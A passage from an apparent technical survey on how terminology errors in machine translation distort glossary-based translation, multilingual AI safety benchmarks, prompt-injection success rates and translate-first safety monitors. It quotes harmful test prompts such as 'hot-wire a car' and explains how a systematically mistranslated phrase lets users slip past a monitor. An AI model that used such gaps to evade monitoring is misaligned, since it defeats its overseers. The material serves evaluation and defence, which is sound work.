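AIDAterm's lead over the o3 system is only 0.3 points, or about five of the test's 1,589 term occurrences. Its lead in overall quality is larger, at 75.0 against 71.0. But every version of AIDAterm except the one with older models uses models that came out after WMT published the test and could have been trained on the test data.

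Di Rosa attributes the pipeline's results more to its design than to its models, but the evidence on terms is mixed. Only one comparison used GPT-5 both alone and within the pipeline, with glossaries combined by batch. GPT-5 alone was 1.6 points more accurate on terms, but the pipeline produced better translations overall. The pipeline also processes about four times as much text as a single model.

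DATAmundi.ai's production data shows that a system with a high benchmark score can still produce translations that need editing. Professional translators left unchanged only 42 percent of 4,418 passages of specialized scientific and engineering text translated from English into Polish. Their edits covered every kind of problem, so the figure doesn't show how many passages had terminology errors.

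### Splitting documents and filtering glossaries

An organization's full glossary rarely belongs in the prompt. It takes up space that the text needs, and most entries do not apply to the passage. Liao and Melero's pipeline for SalamandraTA, an open model with seven billion parameters, handles this in three steps:

1. It splits the document at line breaks into chunks of about 500 words.
2. For each chunk, it searches the glossary and passes on only the entries whose source term occurs there, either word for word or in another form of the same word.
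3. It translates each chunk with its short glossary and joins the results in the original order.

The program compares the layout of each translated chunk with the source and retranslates line by line any chunk that doesn't match. It then scores every segment and edits those with low scores, but an edit must not lower term accuracy.

The filter can introduce errors of its own. An entry for "intoxicated" would match "intoxicated users" but not "signs of intoxication," so "intoxication" needs its own entry. If an author shortens a term after its first mention, the entry for the full term will not match later chunks that contain only the short form. The model then translates the short form without guidance, and the team may wrongly conclude that the model did not apply the glossary. If the team logs which entries were sent with each chunk, it can tell whether the filter missed an entry or the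 model did not apply it.

Short chunks need few glossary entries, but they give the model less context for interpreting ambiguous words. A term without a glossary entry may also be translated differently in different chunks. STITCH, one of the WMT25 systems, translated each document as a whole, supplying the terms for each paragraph as the model reached it and removing those already used. This approach is still unproven, since STITCH had the lowest term accuracy of the four participants.

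WMT26 (2026) describes a task that tested glossary filtering, using documents of about 2,000 words and one large glossary for each collection. In the part of the task with a glossary, systems translated engineering and technology texts from Spanish into Basque and from English into Polish, as well as medical texts into Polish. Both target languages have many word endings, so copying a term's dictionary form would often be ungrammatical. Liao and Melero give results for the eight systems, out of 22, with the best term accuracy. The scoring reduced words to their dictionary forms before comparing them.

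| System | Polish | Basque | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 93.6% | 99.1% | 96.4% |
| Agentic-OPUS | 95.4% | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| COZY flash | 94.4% | 96.3% | 95.4% |
| HW-TSC | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| COZY | 93.6% | 96.4% | 95.0% |
| Agentic-Sonnet | 95.2% | 94.3% | 94.7% |
| TaT | 97.2% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| SalamandraTA | 94.2% in all, see below | | 94.2% |
| CUNI-UFAL | 91.6% | 95.2% | 93.4% |

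SalamandraTA scored 93.2 percent in Polish and 95.2 percent in Basque. Only two of the 22 submissions beat it on both average term accuracy and quality, although it is a small model that anyone can download. These scores are well above the 73 to 84 percent achieved on the WMT25 documents, but the languages, subjects and scoring had all changed, so the difference does not show how much systems improved in a year.

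Five of the eight systems used the approved Polish terms more often than the human translator did, but that does not make their translations better. The Polish glossary gave *klapa bagażnika* for both "boot lid" and "trunk lid," the British and American names for the same car part. A system that follows the glossary translates "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" as *zarówno klapa bagażnika, jak i klapa bagażnika*, which names the same part twice. Any human editor would remove the repetition and lose a point for leaving out an approved term.

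For car parts, the repetition is only clumsy. In a safety policy, two source terms with the same approved translation may mean that the glossary has erased a distinction. If "threat" and "warning" both became *aviso*, a system with perfect term accuracy would use the same word for both throughout. A team can find such cases before translation by sorting the glossary by target term and looking for duplicates.

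### Choosing and testing a commercial glossary feature

Published scores for commercial services may not reflect how well their glossary features work. Kocmi and colleagues tested many systems on the WMT25 terminology texts. DeepL scored 47.8 and Google Translate 38.1, while several open language models scored above 90. The researchers describe giving each system the glossary with an instruction to apply it, but they do not say whether they used the two services' separate glossary features. The low scores are close to what other systems achieved on the sentences without any terms, so they probably show what happens when a service does not apply the glossary.

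A buyer can learn more from a short test. The team uploads its glossary, translates a few sentences with and without it, and asks a bilingual reader to check the results. With the single entry "intoxicated" → *ebrio*, these five sentences would expose the main weaknesses:

| Test sentence | Correct Spanish word | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Never tell intoxicated users that they can drive." | *ebrios* | The service inserts the dictionary form |
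| "She was too intoxicated to drive." | *ebria* | It ignores gender |
| "Call an ambulance for workers intoxicated by carbon monoxide." | *intoxicados* | It forces the term into the wrong sense |
| "INTOXICATED USERS MUST NOT DRIVE." | *EBRIOS* | Capital letters prevent a match |
| "Look for signs of intoxication." | *embriaguez* | Related words need their own entries |

If the translations with and without the glossary are identical, the service may not be applying it. The glossary may, for example, be set up for the wrong pair of languages.

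Longer glossary entries can compensate when a service does not inflect words. The entry "intoxicated users" → *usuarios ebrios* gives the adjective the right ending and does not affect the carbon monoxide sentence. But the glossary then needs an entry for each common phrase, and it will miss unusual ones.

The choice of method depends on which mistakes the team can tolerate. For tool names and other fixed strings, a placeholder or a forced match is safest because the correct output is always the same. For words with several senses or many endings, a language model with the glossary entry in its prompt usually works better, with a word search afterwards that sends every missing term to a reviewer. If a service offers only forced replacement, the team should leave ambiguous words out of the uploaded glossary and check them separately.

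Cost also matters when a pipeline translates every message. A four-step system like AIDAterm makes more sense for a policy that thousands of people will read than for a stream of chat logs. For the logs, a single prompt with filtered terms is cheaper, and the team can run the second pass only on passages where the word search finds a critical term missing.

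## Translating test prompts for safety evaluations

In a safety evaluation, testers send a model a set of test prompts, many of them harmful requests, and record how often the model helps. The harm in a request often depends on one word, so mistranslating that word can change what the test measures.

### How a wrong term changes the result

Translation can weaken the word that makes a test prompt harmful. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an English prompt that asked a model to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used the more neutral *menyalin* ("copy"). Helping someone copy handwriting is harmless, so a model that complied would look safer in Malay than it is.

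A translation error can make a prompt useless as a test. Another Malay prompt was supposed to ask the model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish, but the translation had changed the word to "Helo." The model refused because "Helo" is not an English word. An evaluator counting refusals would include this one, although it had nothing to do with safety.

A translation can also be more explicit than the original. If an English prompt uses "ice" for methamphetamine and the Spanish version says *metanfetamina*, a model may refuse the formal name but answer a user who types the Spanish slang, *cristal*. Other errors can make harmless prompts sound dangerous. "How do I shoot a wedding in low light?" could become a question about firing a gun at a wedding (*disparar en una boda*), and the model would look overcautious for refusing it.

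The direction of the bias depends on what the evaluators count:

| Error in a harmful prompt | Test counts harmful answers | Test counts refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened term | Model looks safer | Model looks less safe |
| Wrong, harmless concept | Model looks safer | Model looks less safe |
| More explicit term | Model looks safer | Model looks safer |

Some scoring rules can penalize a model for a translation error. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, counts an off-topic or incoherent answer as low safety even if it contains nothing harmful. This prevents a model from getting credit for misunderstanding a request. But if the translation changed the request, a sensible answer to the translated prompt is off topic for the English one, and a judge who reads only the English would give it a low safety score.

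### Calculating the bias

Suppose a team translates 1,000 harmful prompts and 74 percent of the translations are adequate. The model gives harmful answers to 40 percent of those. The other 26 percent have lost their harmful meaning, and the model gives harmful answers to only 10 percent of them. The measured rate is:

0.74 × 40% + 0.26 × 10% = 32.2%

Suppose the model's true rate in the target language is 40 percent, but the mistranslated prompts give a measured rate of 32 percent. If the model's rate in English is also 32 percent, the team will report that the two languages are equally safe and miss a gap of 8 points. With 1,000 prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the measured rate runs from about 29 to 35 percent, which excludes the true rate.

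In general, if a is the share of adequate translations, h the harmful answer rate on those, and w the rate on the rest:

measured rate = a × h + (1 − a) × w

bias = (1 − a) × (w − h)

Inadequate translations can bias the result by no more than their share of the prompts. If reviewers find that 11 percent of the prompts are flawed, the result can be off by at most 11 percentage points in either direction. This limit assumes that the remaining translations are as dangerous as the originals, which may not be true if the translator made every prompt slightly more formal.

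Flawed prompts also make models look more alike. If a second model gives harmful answers to 10 percent of the prompts whether or not the translation is adequate, the measured difference between the two models would be 22 points instead of 30.

### A joint exercise in ten languages

The Malay examples come from a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and other official bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore's institute ran the tests on the open-weight models Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The tests covered English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The exercise took place in the months up to February 2025, so both models are now old.

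The teams newly translated more than 6,000 prompts. The full English set had 699 prompts from three public collections. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and prompt injection, which is text designed to make a model ignore its instructions. Some languages got only part of the set, such as Cantonese, which had about 150 prompts.

Most teams combined machine translation with review by native speakers. The Canadian team used Microsoft's Bing Translator, and its Cantonese output needed heavy editing because it kept switching to Mandarin. For Telugu, one native speaker corrected machine translations of English prompts. Some of those prompts had been translated from Japanese, so any mistake in the English carried over into the Telugu.

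The translators had written rules to leave ciphers, computer code, file names, personal names and numerals unchanged. To avoid inventions such as "fake wisdom" for artificial intelligence, they also had to keep technical terms in English unless they were sure of the official equivalent. No rule covered English words that a prompt asks the model to work on, which may be why "Hello" became "Helo."

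Human annotators judged 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's, averaged across the languages. Results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English ones. The gap was much wider for prompt injection. The Japanese team found that injections succeeded against one model 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English, and against the other 33 percent of the time in Japanese and 23 percent in English.

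Averages hid some of these differences. In French, the overall gap was only about one point, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French than in English on private information and 8 to 10 points worse on prompt injection. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, one model scored about 14 points lower in English than in its best language.

When a model's English answer and its answer in another language received different verdicts, the content of the answers differed in more than 80 percent of cases. The remaining differences came from the annotators' judgment. Vij and colleagues find this encouraging, but it does not rule out translation errors, because a prompt changed in translation also produces a different answer.

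A model can also misread an adequate translation. Given a Telugu question about a student named Atsushi Kuwata at Bunkyo High School, one model read the names as "Atmakur Kuvata Bank High School." It then refused, saying it had no access to private information. The refusal was acceptable, but the model had not understood the question.

The teams concluded that translators should adapt prompts to each language and culture, not just translate them literally. A copyright prompt about T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* shows why. The team wrote the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong readers but judged the answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The poem's copyright expired there in 2016, so even a perfect translation would not have tested for copyright infringement.

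But adaptation makes comparison harder. If a team replaces Eliot with a living Hong Kong poet, the Cantonese prompt is no longer the same question as the English one. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that equivalence is hard to achieve even when someone rewrites every prompt from scratch. They give no error rate for their translations, so readers cannot use the bias formula to correct their results.

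### Translation errors in benchmarks

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of translation errors on tests of knowledge and reasoning rather than safety. They used DeepL translations of five English benchmarks into 20 European languages. Professional translators marked the errors in 225 items, 25 in each of nine languages.

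Four language models then marked errors in the same items. GPT-5.2 came closest to the professionals, with an F1 score of 0.55 for finding the same passages. The next best model scored 0.23.

To estimate the effect on scores, the researchers had eight models answer 651 translated questions from three of the benchmarks. They also recorded whether each model had answered the English original correctly. They then used logistic regression to relate translation errors to wrong answers, controlling for the English result, flaws in the English question, the language, the benchmark and the model.

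Answers were about 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to be correct when the translation contained an error. Among questions that the model had solved in English, the difference was 6 to 11 points. GPT-5.2 marked at least one error in the translations behind 63 percent of the answers, which implies an average loss of about 4.3 points (0.63 × 6.76). Many of those errors may have been slips in grammar or style, since any marked error counted. The estimate is a correlation, so some of the difference could have other causes.

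Some errors changed the question completely:

| English | Translation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two answer options, "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" | The same Slovenian phrase for both | The options are identical |
| "Wrong," in a moral judgment | French *faux*, "false" | The question becomes one about facts |
| "600 C.E.–1450 C.E." | French for "600 to 1450 B.C.E." | The question covers the wrong period |
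| The "estates" of two dead people sue a company | Romanian *averea*, their wealth | The party that can sue disappears |
| "A pound of almonds" | Romanian for "a kilogram of almonds" | The price applies to a different amount |

The researchers estimated how the eight models would have scored without translation errors. The estimated scores were 1 to 4.6 points higher, but the ranking hardly changed. A team may therefore still be able to identify the best model at French from a flawed translation, but the errors distort the absolute score it needs to decide whether a model is safe enough in French.

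Safety evaluators cannot simply add 4.3 points to their own results. An error that garbles a question usually lowers the score on a knowledge test, but it can raise or lower the score on a safety test, depending on the term and the scoring.

### Why safeguards weaken in some languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate translation problems from other causes. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts with translations into nine languages. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most at several randomness settings, for 61 configurations in all. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, producing 1.9 million responses.

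Their method comes from educational testing, where statisticians use it to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols mean:

- **θ** is the model's general safety, and **δ** adjusts it for the language.
- **β** is the difficulty of the prompt in English, and **γ** is the general difficulty of the language.
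- **τ** is any extra difficulty that this prompt has in this language.
- **α** is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

A mistranslated prompt should have an unusual τ. A high τ means models gave unsafe answers to the prompt more often than expected from their general safety, the language and the English prompt.

Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated all 945 translations into their languages. They found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 noticeably flawed, 11 percent in total. The researchers had not expected this from a collection whose creators described it as natively translated.

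Translation quality nevertheless explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ. The picture was different at the extremes. Among the 50 highest values of τ, the researchers found six severe mistranslations, compared with about two that they would expect by chance. Four of the six were:

| English | Meaning of the translation | τ | Answers rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hot-wire a car" | Warm up a car (Bengali) | 8.2 | 43% |
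| "Sell drugs to kids" | Sell medicine to children (Bengali) | 5.2 | 70% |
| "Roofie someone's drink" | Secretly drink someone's drink (Chinese) | 1.8 | 91% |
| "Nuke a country" | Let a country build nuclear weapons (Bengali) | 1.3 | 69% |

These findings are compatible. Only about 4 percent of the translations were poor, so even a large effect on those prompts would explain little of the variation across all of them. The 1 percent figure also reflects only differences between prompts within the same language. If a translation system weakened every prompt in a language by the same amount, the loss would appear in γ and leave τ unchanged.

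The mistranslations in the table removed much of the harm from the prompts, yet they made the models look less safe. A likely reason is that the LLM judge gave its two safe grades to refusals and had no grade for a harmless answer to a harmless question, so advice on warming up a car might have counted as a failure. The softer wording may also have got past the models' safeguards even though the models could still infer what the prompt meant. The researchers do not separate these explanations.

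One bad prompt can distort the result for a whole category. Zhang and colleagues found that theft had the highest average τ, 4.0, among the 100 most extreme combinations of prompt and language. But at least eight of the 18 theft entries were the hot-wiring prompt in different languages. Without those eight, theft's average would be about 2.1, slightly lower than for hate speech or bullying.

Translation may not fully explain the result even for that prompt. The Thai version had a τ of 7.9, almost as high as the Bengali version's, but was not among the severe mistranslations. Native speakers also examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. For example, a request for someone's Social Security number may seem less sensitive in a country that has no such number.

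### Is the language gap real?

Zhang and colleagues found that models differed in which language made them least safe. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, while 22 of the 61 configurations, including all the Grok and DeepSeek ones, were least safe in English. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22 percent of English prompts and 12 percent of Bengali ones. These differences are evidence against poor translation as the cause of the safety gap between languages, because all the models received the same prompts and poor translation should tend to shift their results in the same direction.

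Misunderstanding does not explain that reversal. The researchers checked Grok's responses in English and three low-resource languages for signs of misunderstanding and found them in 2.2 percent of responses. Correcting for these changed the rates by less than one percentage point. The researchers also found the reversal in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, a different translated collection.

The size of a gap also helps show whether translation errors could have caused it. Such errors alone could produce the 37-point difference in Japanese prompt injection only if they had spoiled at least 37 percent of the prompts, which is unlikely after review by native speakers. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a study of AI agents that retrieve information, removing inadequate Igbo translations narrowed the gap with English from 27.5 to 23.3 points.

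Small gaps between languages are harder to interpret, and gaps in recent tests are often small. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares 14 models' safety scores on English prompts with their scores across four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both. The other 12 averaged 0.03 lower across the four languages than in English, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since a quarter of the four-language sample is English, the drop on the other three languages is about 0.04. If 11 percent of a test's translations were flawed, as in the checked part of MultiJail, the flaws could create or hide a gap of that size.

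*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) examines how the drawbacks of safety training differ between languages, and considers translation quality an implausible explanation for the differences. The study checked its translations with automatic quality estimation, native speakers' ratings of 50 prompts per language, and a second round of judging on back-translated text. These checks leave room for doubt, because quality estimation often misses a single wrong term and the second round of judging mainly tests the judge. Even if all 50 rated prompts in a language were perfect, up to 6 percent of the rest could be flawed.

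The evidence suggests that the gap is real and differs between models, and that translation errors distort it by a few points. This distortion matters most for close comparisons, categories with few prompts, and languages in which nobody has checked the translations.

### A procedure for translating prompts

Before translation, someone should remove English prompts that are not harmful or do not apply in the target country. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 review MultiJail, it rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as benign or mostly harmless. One asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details, and a good translation would not make such a prompt a better test.

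For each remaining prompt, the team marks the word that makes the request harmful, such as "forge" or "hot-wire," and adds it to a glossary with an agreed translation. The Malay team in the joint exercise suggested a similar list of standard verbs and nouns for all languages. The translation has to match the original's tone as well as its meaning, so slang should be translated as slang. A glossary written for policies that translates "ice" as *metanfetamina* could make test prompts too explicit. The glossary should also list words that must stay in English because the prompt asks the model to work on them.

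The team should translate test prompts directly from their original language. Translating a Japanese prompt through English, for example, adds another chance for error. A general language model asked to translate a harmful prompt may refuse or soften it, so the team should compare the number of prompts before and after translation and look for apologies or warnings in the output.

A native speaker should compare every prompt with its original and check whether the key term is right, whether the prompt asks for the same thing, and whether the harm is weaker, equally clear or more explicit. Zhang and colleagues told their reviewers to judge only the translation, not how harmful the prompt was, and to choose the lower score when unsure. Under their instructions, turning "hot-wire a car" into "start a car" counts as a loss of meaning even if the grammar is perfect.

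A second person can review the first translator's work, as in XSafety. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that XSafety's machine translations went through two rounds of professional proofreading, and that more than 99 percent of a random tenth of them then passed inspection. A high pass rate is reassuring only if the inspectors looked for changes in the decisive terms.

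The second translator can also translate a sample of the prompts without seeing the first version. The team then runs both versions through the model. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 30 percent of the prompts in one Spanish version, 36 percent in the other and 26 percent in English. The two Spanish versions differ by 6 points, more than the 4-point gap between the first version and English, so that gap could easily come from word choice. The team should run each version several times, because a model's answers also vary by chance.

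The team removes each flawed prompt from both languages and compares the scores on the remaining prompts. In the earlier example, this would raise the measured rate from 32 to 40 percent. The English rate could change too, because prompts full of slang are hard to translate and may be easier or harder for the model to refuse. Permanently removing those prompts would narrow the test, so the team should correct them, run them again and report the results before and after.

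A team needs translated prompts to compare languages and prompts written in the target language to find local problems. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that translated benchmarks keep the English source's idea of what counts as harm. It instead has 25 harm subcategories for each country, based on local institutions, platforms and laws. Prompts written in the target language avoid translation errors and can include threats that an English author would not think of. But they have no exact English counterpart, so a difference in scores may only mean that one set is harder.

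*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety evaluation, recommends interpreting harmful answers and refusals separately, so the team should report a figure for each. It should give a third figure for harmless or off-topic answers, because prompts weakened by translation tend to produce them. If that share is much higher in one language than in English, a native speaker should reread those prompts before anyone draws a conclusion about the model.

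## Translating text for monitors and judges

An evaluator can still estimate a rate when a few prompts are badly translated, but a monitor has to decide about one message at a time. An operator whose users write in many languages can build a monitor in three ways:

1. Translate every message into English and give the result to an English classifier or LLM judge.
2. Give the original message to a classifier that reads many languages.
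3. Do both, and send each message on which the two disagree to a person.

The first design lets the operator use English classifiers, which are trained on far more data, and gives English-speaking staff text they can read. The second has no live translation step that could change a term, but most languages have little labeled text for training a classifier. The third runs two systems on every message and needs reviewers who can read the original.

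### What one mistranslated term does to the catch rate

Suppose an English classifier catches 90 percent of harmful messages when the translation is right. A key term, such as a slang name for a drug, occurs in 40 percent of the harmful messages. The translation layer gets it wrong in 30 percent of those, and the classifier then catches only 20 percent. For 1,000 harmful messages, the result is:

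| Harmful messages | Number | Catch rate | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the term | 600 | 90% | 540 |
| With the term, translated correctly | 280 | 90% | 252 |
| With the term, mistranslated | 120 | 20% | 24 |
| All | 1,000 | 82% | 816 |

Recall, here the share of harmful messages that the monitor catches, falls from 90 to 82 percent. Among the 400 messages with the term, the monitor catches 276, or 69 percent. In general:

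lost recall = share with the term × mistranslation rate × drop in catch rate

In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 8.4 points. A team that looks only at overall recall might accept 82 percent without learning that nearly a third of the messages about this drug go undetected.

The 30 percent is also unlikely to be spread evenly, since translation systems tend to repeat their errors. If the system fails whenever the term appears in a certain phrase, the monitor catches only a fifth of the messages with that phrase, and anyone who notices this can keep using the phrase. If the system always mistranslates the term, recall drops to 20 percent for messages that contain it and to 62 percent overall.

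A test set made by translating English messages could miss all of this. When the monitor translates them back into English, it may restore the original term, just as a back-translation can. The team would then measure recall of about 90 percent on translated text rather than on messages users wrote.

### Where translating first wins

In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) compared the first two designs on toxic and hateful comments. They used ten collections of real, human-labeled posts covering 17 languages: Amharic, Arabic, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Kannada, Malayalam, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Tamil, Telugu, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian.

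The researchers translated the posts into English with three general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B) and NLLB, a dedicated translation system from Meta that covers 200 languages. They also trained a version of Llama further on translation. They combined these systems with eight ordinary toxicity classifiers and an LLM judge, for 27 pipelines in all.

They scored most pipelines by AUC, the probability that the pipeline gives a randomly chosen toxic post a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

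Translating first worked better in 13 of 16 languages when the competing classifier was trained on a different kind of text than the test posts, as off-the-shelf classifiers usually are. For seven languages, the researchers also had a classifier trained on the same collection as the test posts, and translation worked better in only three of them. A team with labeled messages from its own users should therefore try training a classifier on them before building a translation layer.

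The 13 wins may slightly overstate translation's advantage, because the researchers compared the best pipeline of each type for each language, and translation had more combinations to choose from. But when they used the same multilingual classifier for both designs, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages.

The benefit of translating grew with the amount of web text in a language and with translation quality, as estimated by CometKiwi. NLLB's results depended on both more strongly than the language models' did. The researchers warn that translating first could therefore widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages. CometKiwi often fails to detect a single wrong term, so the correlation is weak evidence about terminology in particular. The collections also differed in where the posts came from and how people labeled them, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the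 result for any one language.

The LLM judge was Llama 3.1 8B, and it did worst in low-resource languages. In six of the seven, it was more accurate with an English translation than with the original. An ordinary English classifier given the translation also did better in six of the seven. Llama 3.1 8B is small and old, so a current model might read these languages much better.

### When the translator refuses

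A language model with safety training may refuse to translate a toxic post. The classifier then receives an English refusal instead of a translation, and a pipeline that doesn't check for refusals records the post as harmless. This error is most likely for the posts the monitor is meant to detect.

Bell and colleagues used a separate model to detect refusals in Llama's translations. Refusals were by far the most common in Thai and affected less than 1 percent of posts in eight languages, including Tamil and Amharic. When annotators checked samples of the detected cases, all the Thai and German ones were genuine refusals, but only 40 percent of the Levantine Arabic ones were.

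Further training on translation data reduced refusals in every language, and the retrained model translated every post in the checked samples. The training also raised the AUC in 11 of the 17 languages. The gains were mostly in high-resource languages, and detection got worse in some low-resource languages.

An operator can also send refused messages to a second translator or to a person who reads the language, which requires no retraining.

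### X-Guard, a monitor with its own translator

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, describe a complete monitor that translates first. It works in three steps:

1. A language detector sends English text directly to the safety model and everything else to the translator.
2. The translator, a version of the open model mBART-50, turns the text into English.
3. A safety model with three billion parameters writes a short assessment, labels the text safe or unsafe, and names the kind of harm.

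The researchers suspected that ordinary translation models had been trained on little harmful text. They translated about 39,000 responses, many of them harmful, into 132 languages with Google's translation service, and trained mBART-50 on a million of the resulting pairs. For languages new to the model, this raised its BLEU score from 3.6 to 19.1, which is still poor. For languages it already supported, the score rose from 22.6 to 39.7.

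X-Guard labeled 97.2 percent of test responses correctly in English but 70.4 percent across the 132 languages. The safety model receives English text in both cases, so most of the 27-point drop probably comes from errors in detecting the language and translating. The researchers traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures.

They also compared X-Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a larger classifier from Meta that reads the original text:

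| Language | X-Guard, translates first | Llama Guard 3 8B, reads the original |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

X-Guard did worse in Spanish and French than in Hindi and Thai, although translation systems usually handle Spanish and French well.

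The comparison has two weaknesses. A group of language models labeled the test responses, and X-Guard was trained on labels made in the same way, which gives it an advantage over Llama Guard. The test responses were also translated from English. Translating them back is probably easier than translating what a native speaker would write, and the researchers acknowledge that their data limits X-Guard's ability to handle native slang. On the other hand, some harmful responses may have become harmless when translated from English, in which case X-Guard was marked wrong for correctly calling them safe.

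X-Guard did better on "sandwich" prompts, which hide a question in one language between two harmless questions in others. It translates such prompts one part at a time, and it labeled 83 of 100 correctly, compared with 62 for Llama Guard.

### Classifiers that read the original

Without a translation step, the classifier has to work in the original language. *AfriGuard* tested classifiers this way in ten African languages, with prompts that native speakers had reviewed. Nearly half of the specialized safety classifiers scored an F1 of 53 percent or lower at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. About half of the prompts were unsafe, so guessing would have scored around 50 percent. The classifiers that were better at recognizing unsafe prompts often had a larger gap between their English and African-language results. The English results approximate what the same classifiers could achieve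 after a perfect translation.

Training classifiers in several languages helps a great deal. *CultureGuard* (2025) compared two classifiers built on the same base model. The multilingual one averaged 81.7 out of 100 across the tested languages, and the English-only one averaged 64.2. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a much smaller open classifier, with 0.8 billion parameters, that scored 86.1 on a different multilingual test without translating anything at run time. That test included languages such as Spanish, Russian and Thai and consisted largely of translated English prompts, so the score is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles Igbo or local slang.

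Developers usually get multilingual training data by translating English examples, so the translation happens before training instead of in the live monitor. *CREST* (2025) translated its training data into 13 languages and relied on similarities between languages to cover 100. The classifier can then learn the translator's term errors. If the translator writes *intoxicación* for drunkenness in every Spanish example, the classifier may learn to treat messages about poisoning as messages about alcohol. But developers can have a bilingual reader check and correct the key terms before training, which is impossible with live messages that arrive by the thousand.

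A classifier can also misread a word when no translation is involved. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 specialists who work on harmful content or language technology in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. One described software that shortens words to their roots before classification. It often reduced a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, to the root for "sprout," and the classifier then missed it.

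### The same answers judged in two languages

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, from October 2026, includes a direct test of how translation changes a judge's verdicts. The researchers gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a web page that would help fulfill it. The models fetched the page for 47 percent of the English requests and 67 percent of those in six other languages. GPT-4o then scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted answers scoring 3 or more as harmful.

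To see whether the language of an answer affected its label, the researchers translated a sample of answers into English with NLLB and had GPT-4o score them again. They changed nothing else. In the first four rows of the table, the model answered a request in the language named. In the last two, the request was in English and they told the model to answer in Igbo or Swahili.

| Answers | Number | Same label | Harmful in original | Harmful in English | Safe to harmful | Harmful to safe |
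|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 163 | 72% | 47% | 57% | 31 | 14 |
| Swahili | 148 | 83% | 51% | 59% | 18 | 7 |
| Lao | 75 | 83% | 49% | 59% | 10 | 3 |
| Haitian Creole | 76 | 95% | 49% | 51% | 3 | 1 |
| Igbo, English request | 169 | 86% | 48% | 57% | 20 | 4 |
| Swahili, English request | 171 | 90% | 50% | 49% | 8 | 9 |

The increase in harmful labels was statistically significant in both Igbo rows and in the first Swahili row. The researchers chose the samples to include both safe and harmful answers, so the harm rates do not measure how often the models normally give harmful answers.

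They repeated the test on 312 of the Igbo and Swahili answers with Microsoft's Azure translator. For Igbo answers to Igbo requests, labels based on Azure's English matched labels based on the original 73 percent of the time, and matched labels based on NLLB's English equally often. All three labels agreed on only 60 percent of these answers. Agreement was highest for Swahili answers to English requests, at 86 percent.

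The researchers take consistency across the two translators as evidence that the labels are stable. That conclusion is reasonable for Swahili but too strong for Igbo. The same judge gave different labels to two English translations of the same Igbo answer more than a quarter of the time, so the choice of translator affected the labels about as much as the decision to translate.

No native speakers labeled answers in these four languages, so nobody knows which labels were right. GPT-4o may have missed harmful content in Igbo that became clear in English. A translator may also have turned broken Igbo into fluent English instructions that looked more useful than the original.

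The test also does not isolate terms as the cause. Translation changed the grammar, tone and completeness of the answers as well as their terminology. NLLB also received long answers in pieces, so it lacked context. Measuring the effect of terms would require correcting only the key term in each translation and having the judge score it again.

Many of the changed labels seem to involve borderline answers. When the researchers counted only scores of 4 or 5 as harmful, agreement between labels for the original answers and labels for NLLB's English translations rose to between 90 and 95 percent for Igbo and Swahili. Agreement may have risen partly because two sets of labels match more easily when few answers count as harmful. Changing the judge affected the labels about as much as translating the answers did. On a different selection of untranslated answers in all four languages, Gemini 3.1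 Pro agreed with GPT-4o between 73 and 86 percent of the time.

### Trusting an average and trusting one decision

Swahili answers to English requests had almost the same harm rate before and after translation, yet 17 of the 171 labels changed. Eight answers went from safe to harmful and nine went the other way, so the changes canceled out. If u is the share of labels that change from safe to harmful and d the share that change from harmful to safe:

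change in the harm rate = u − d

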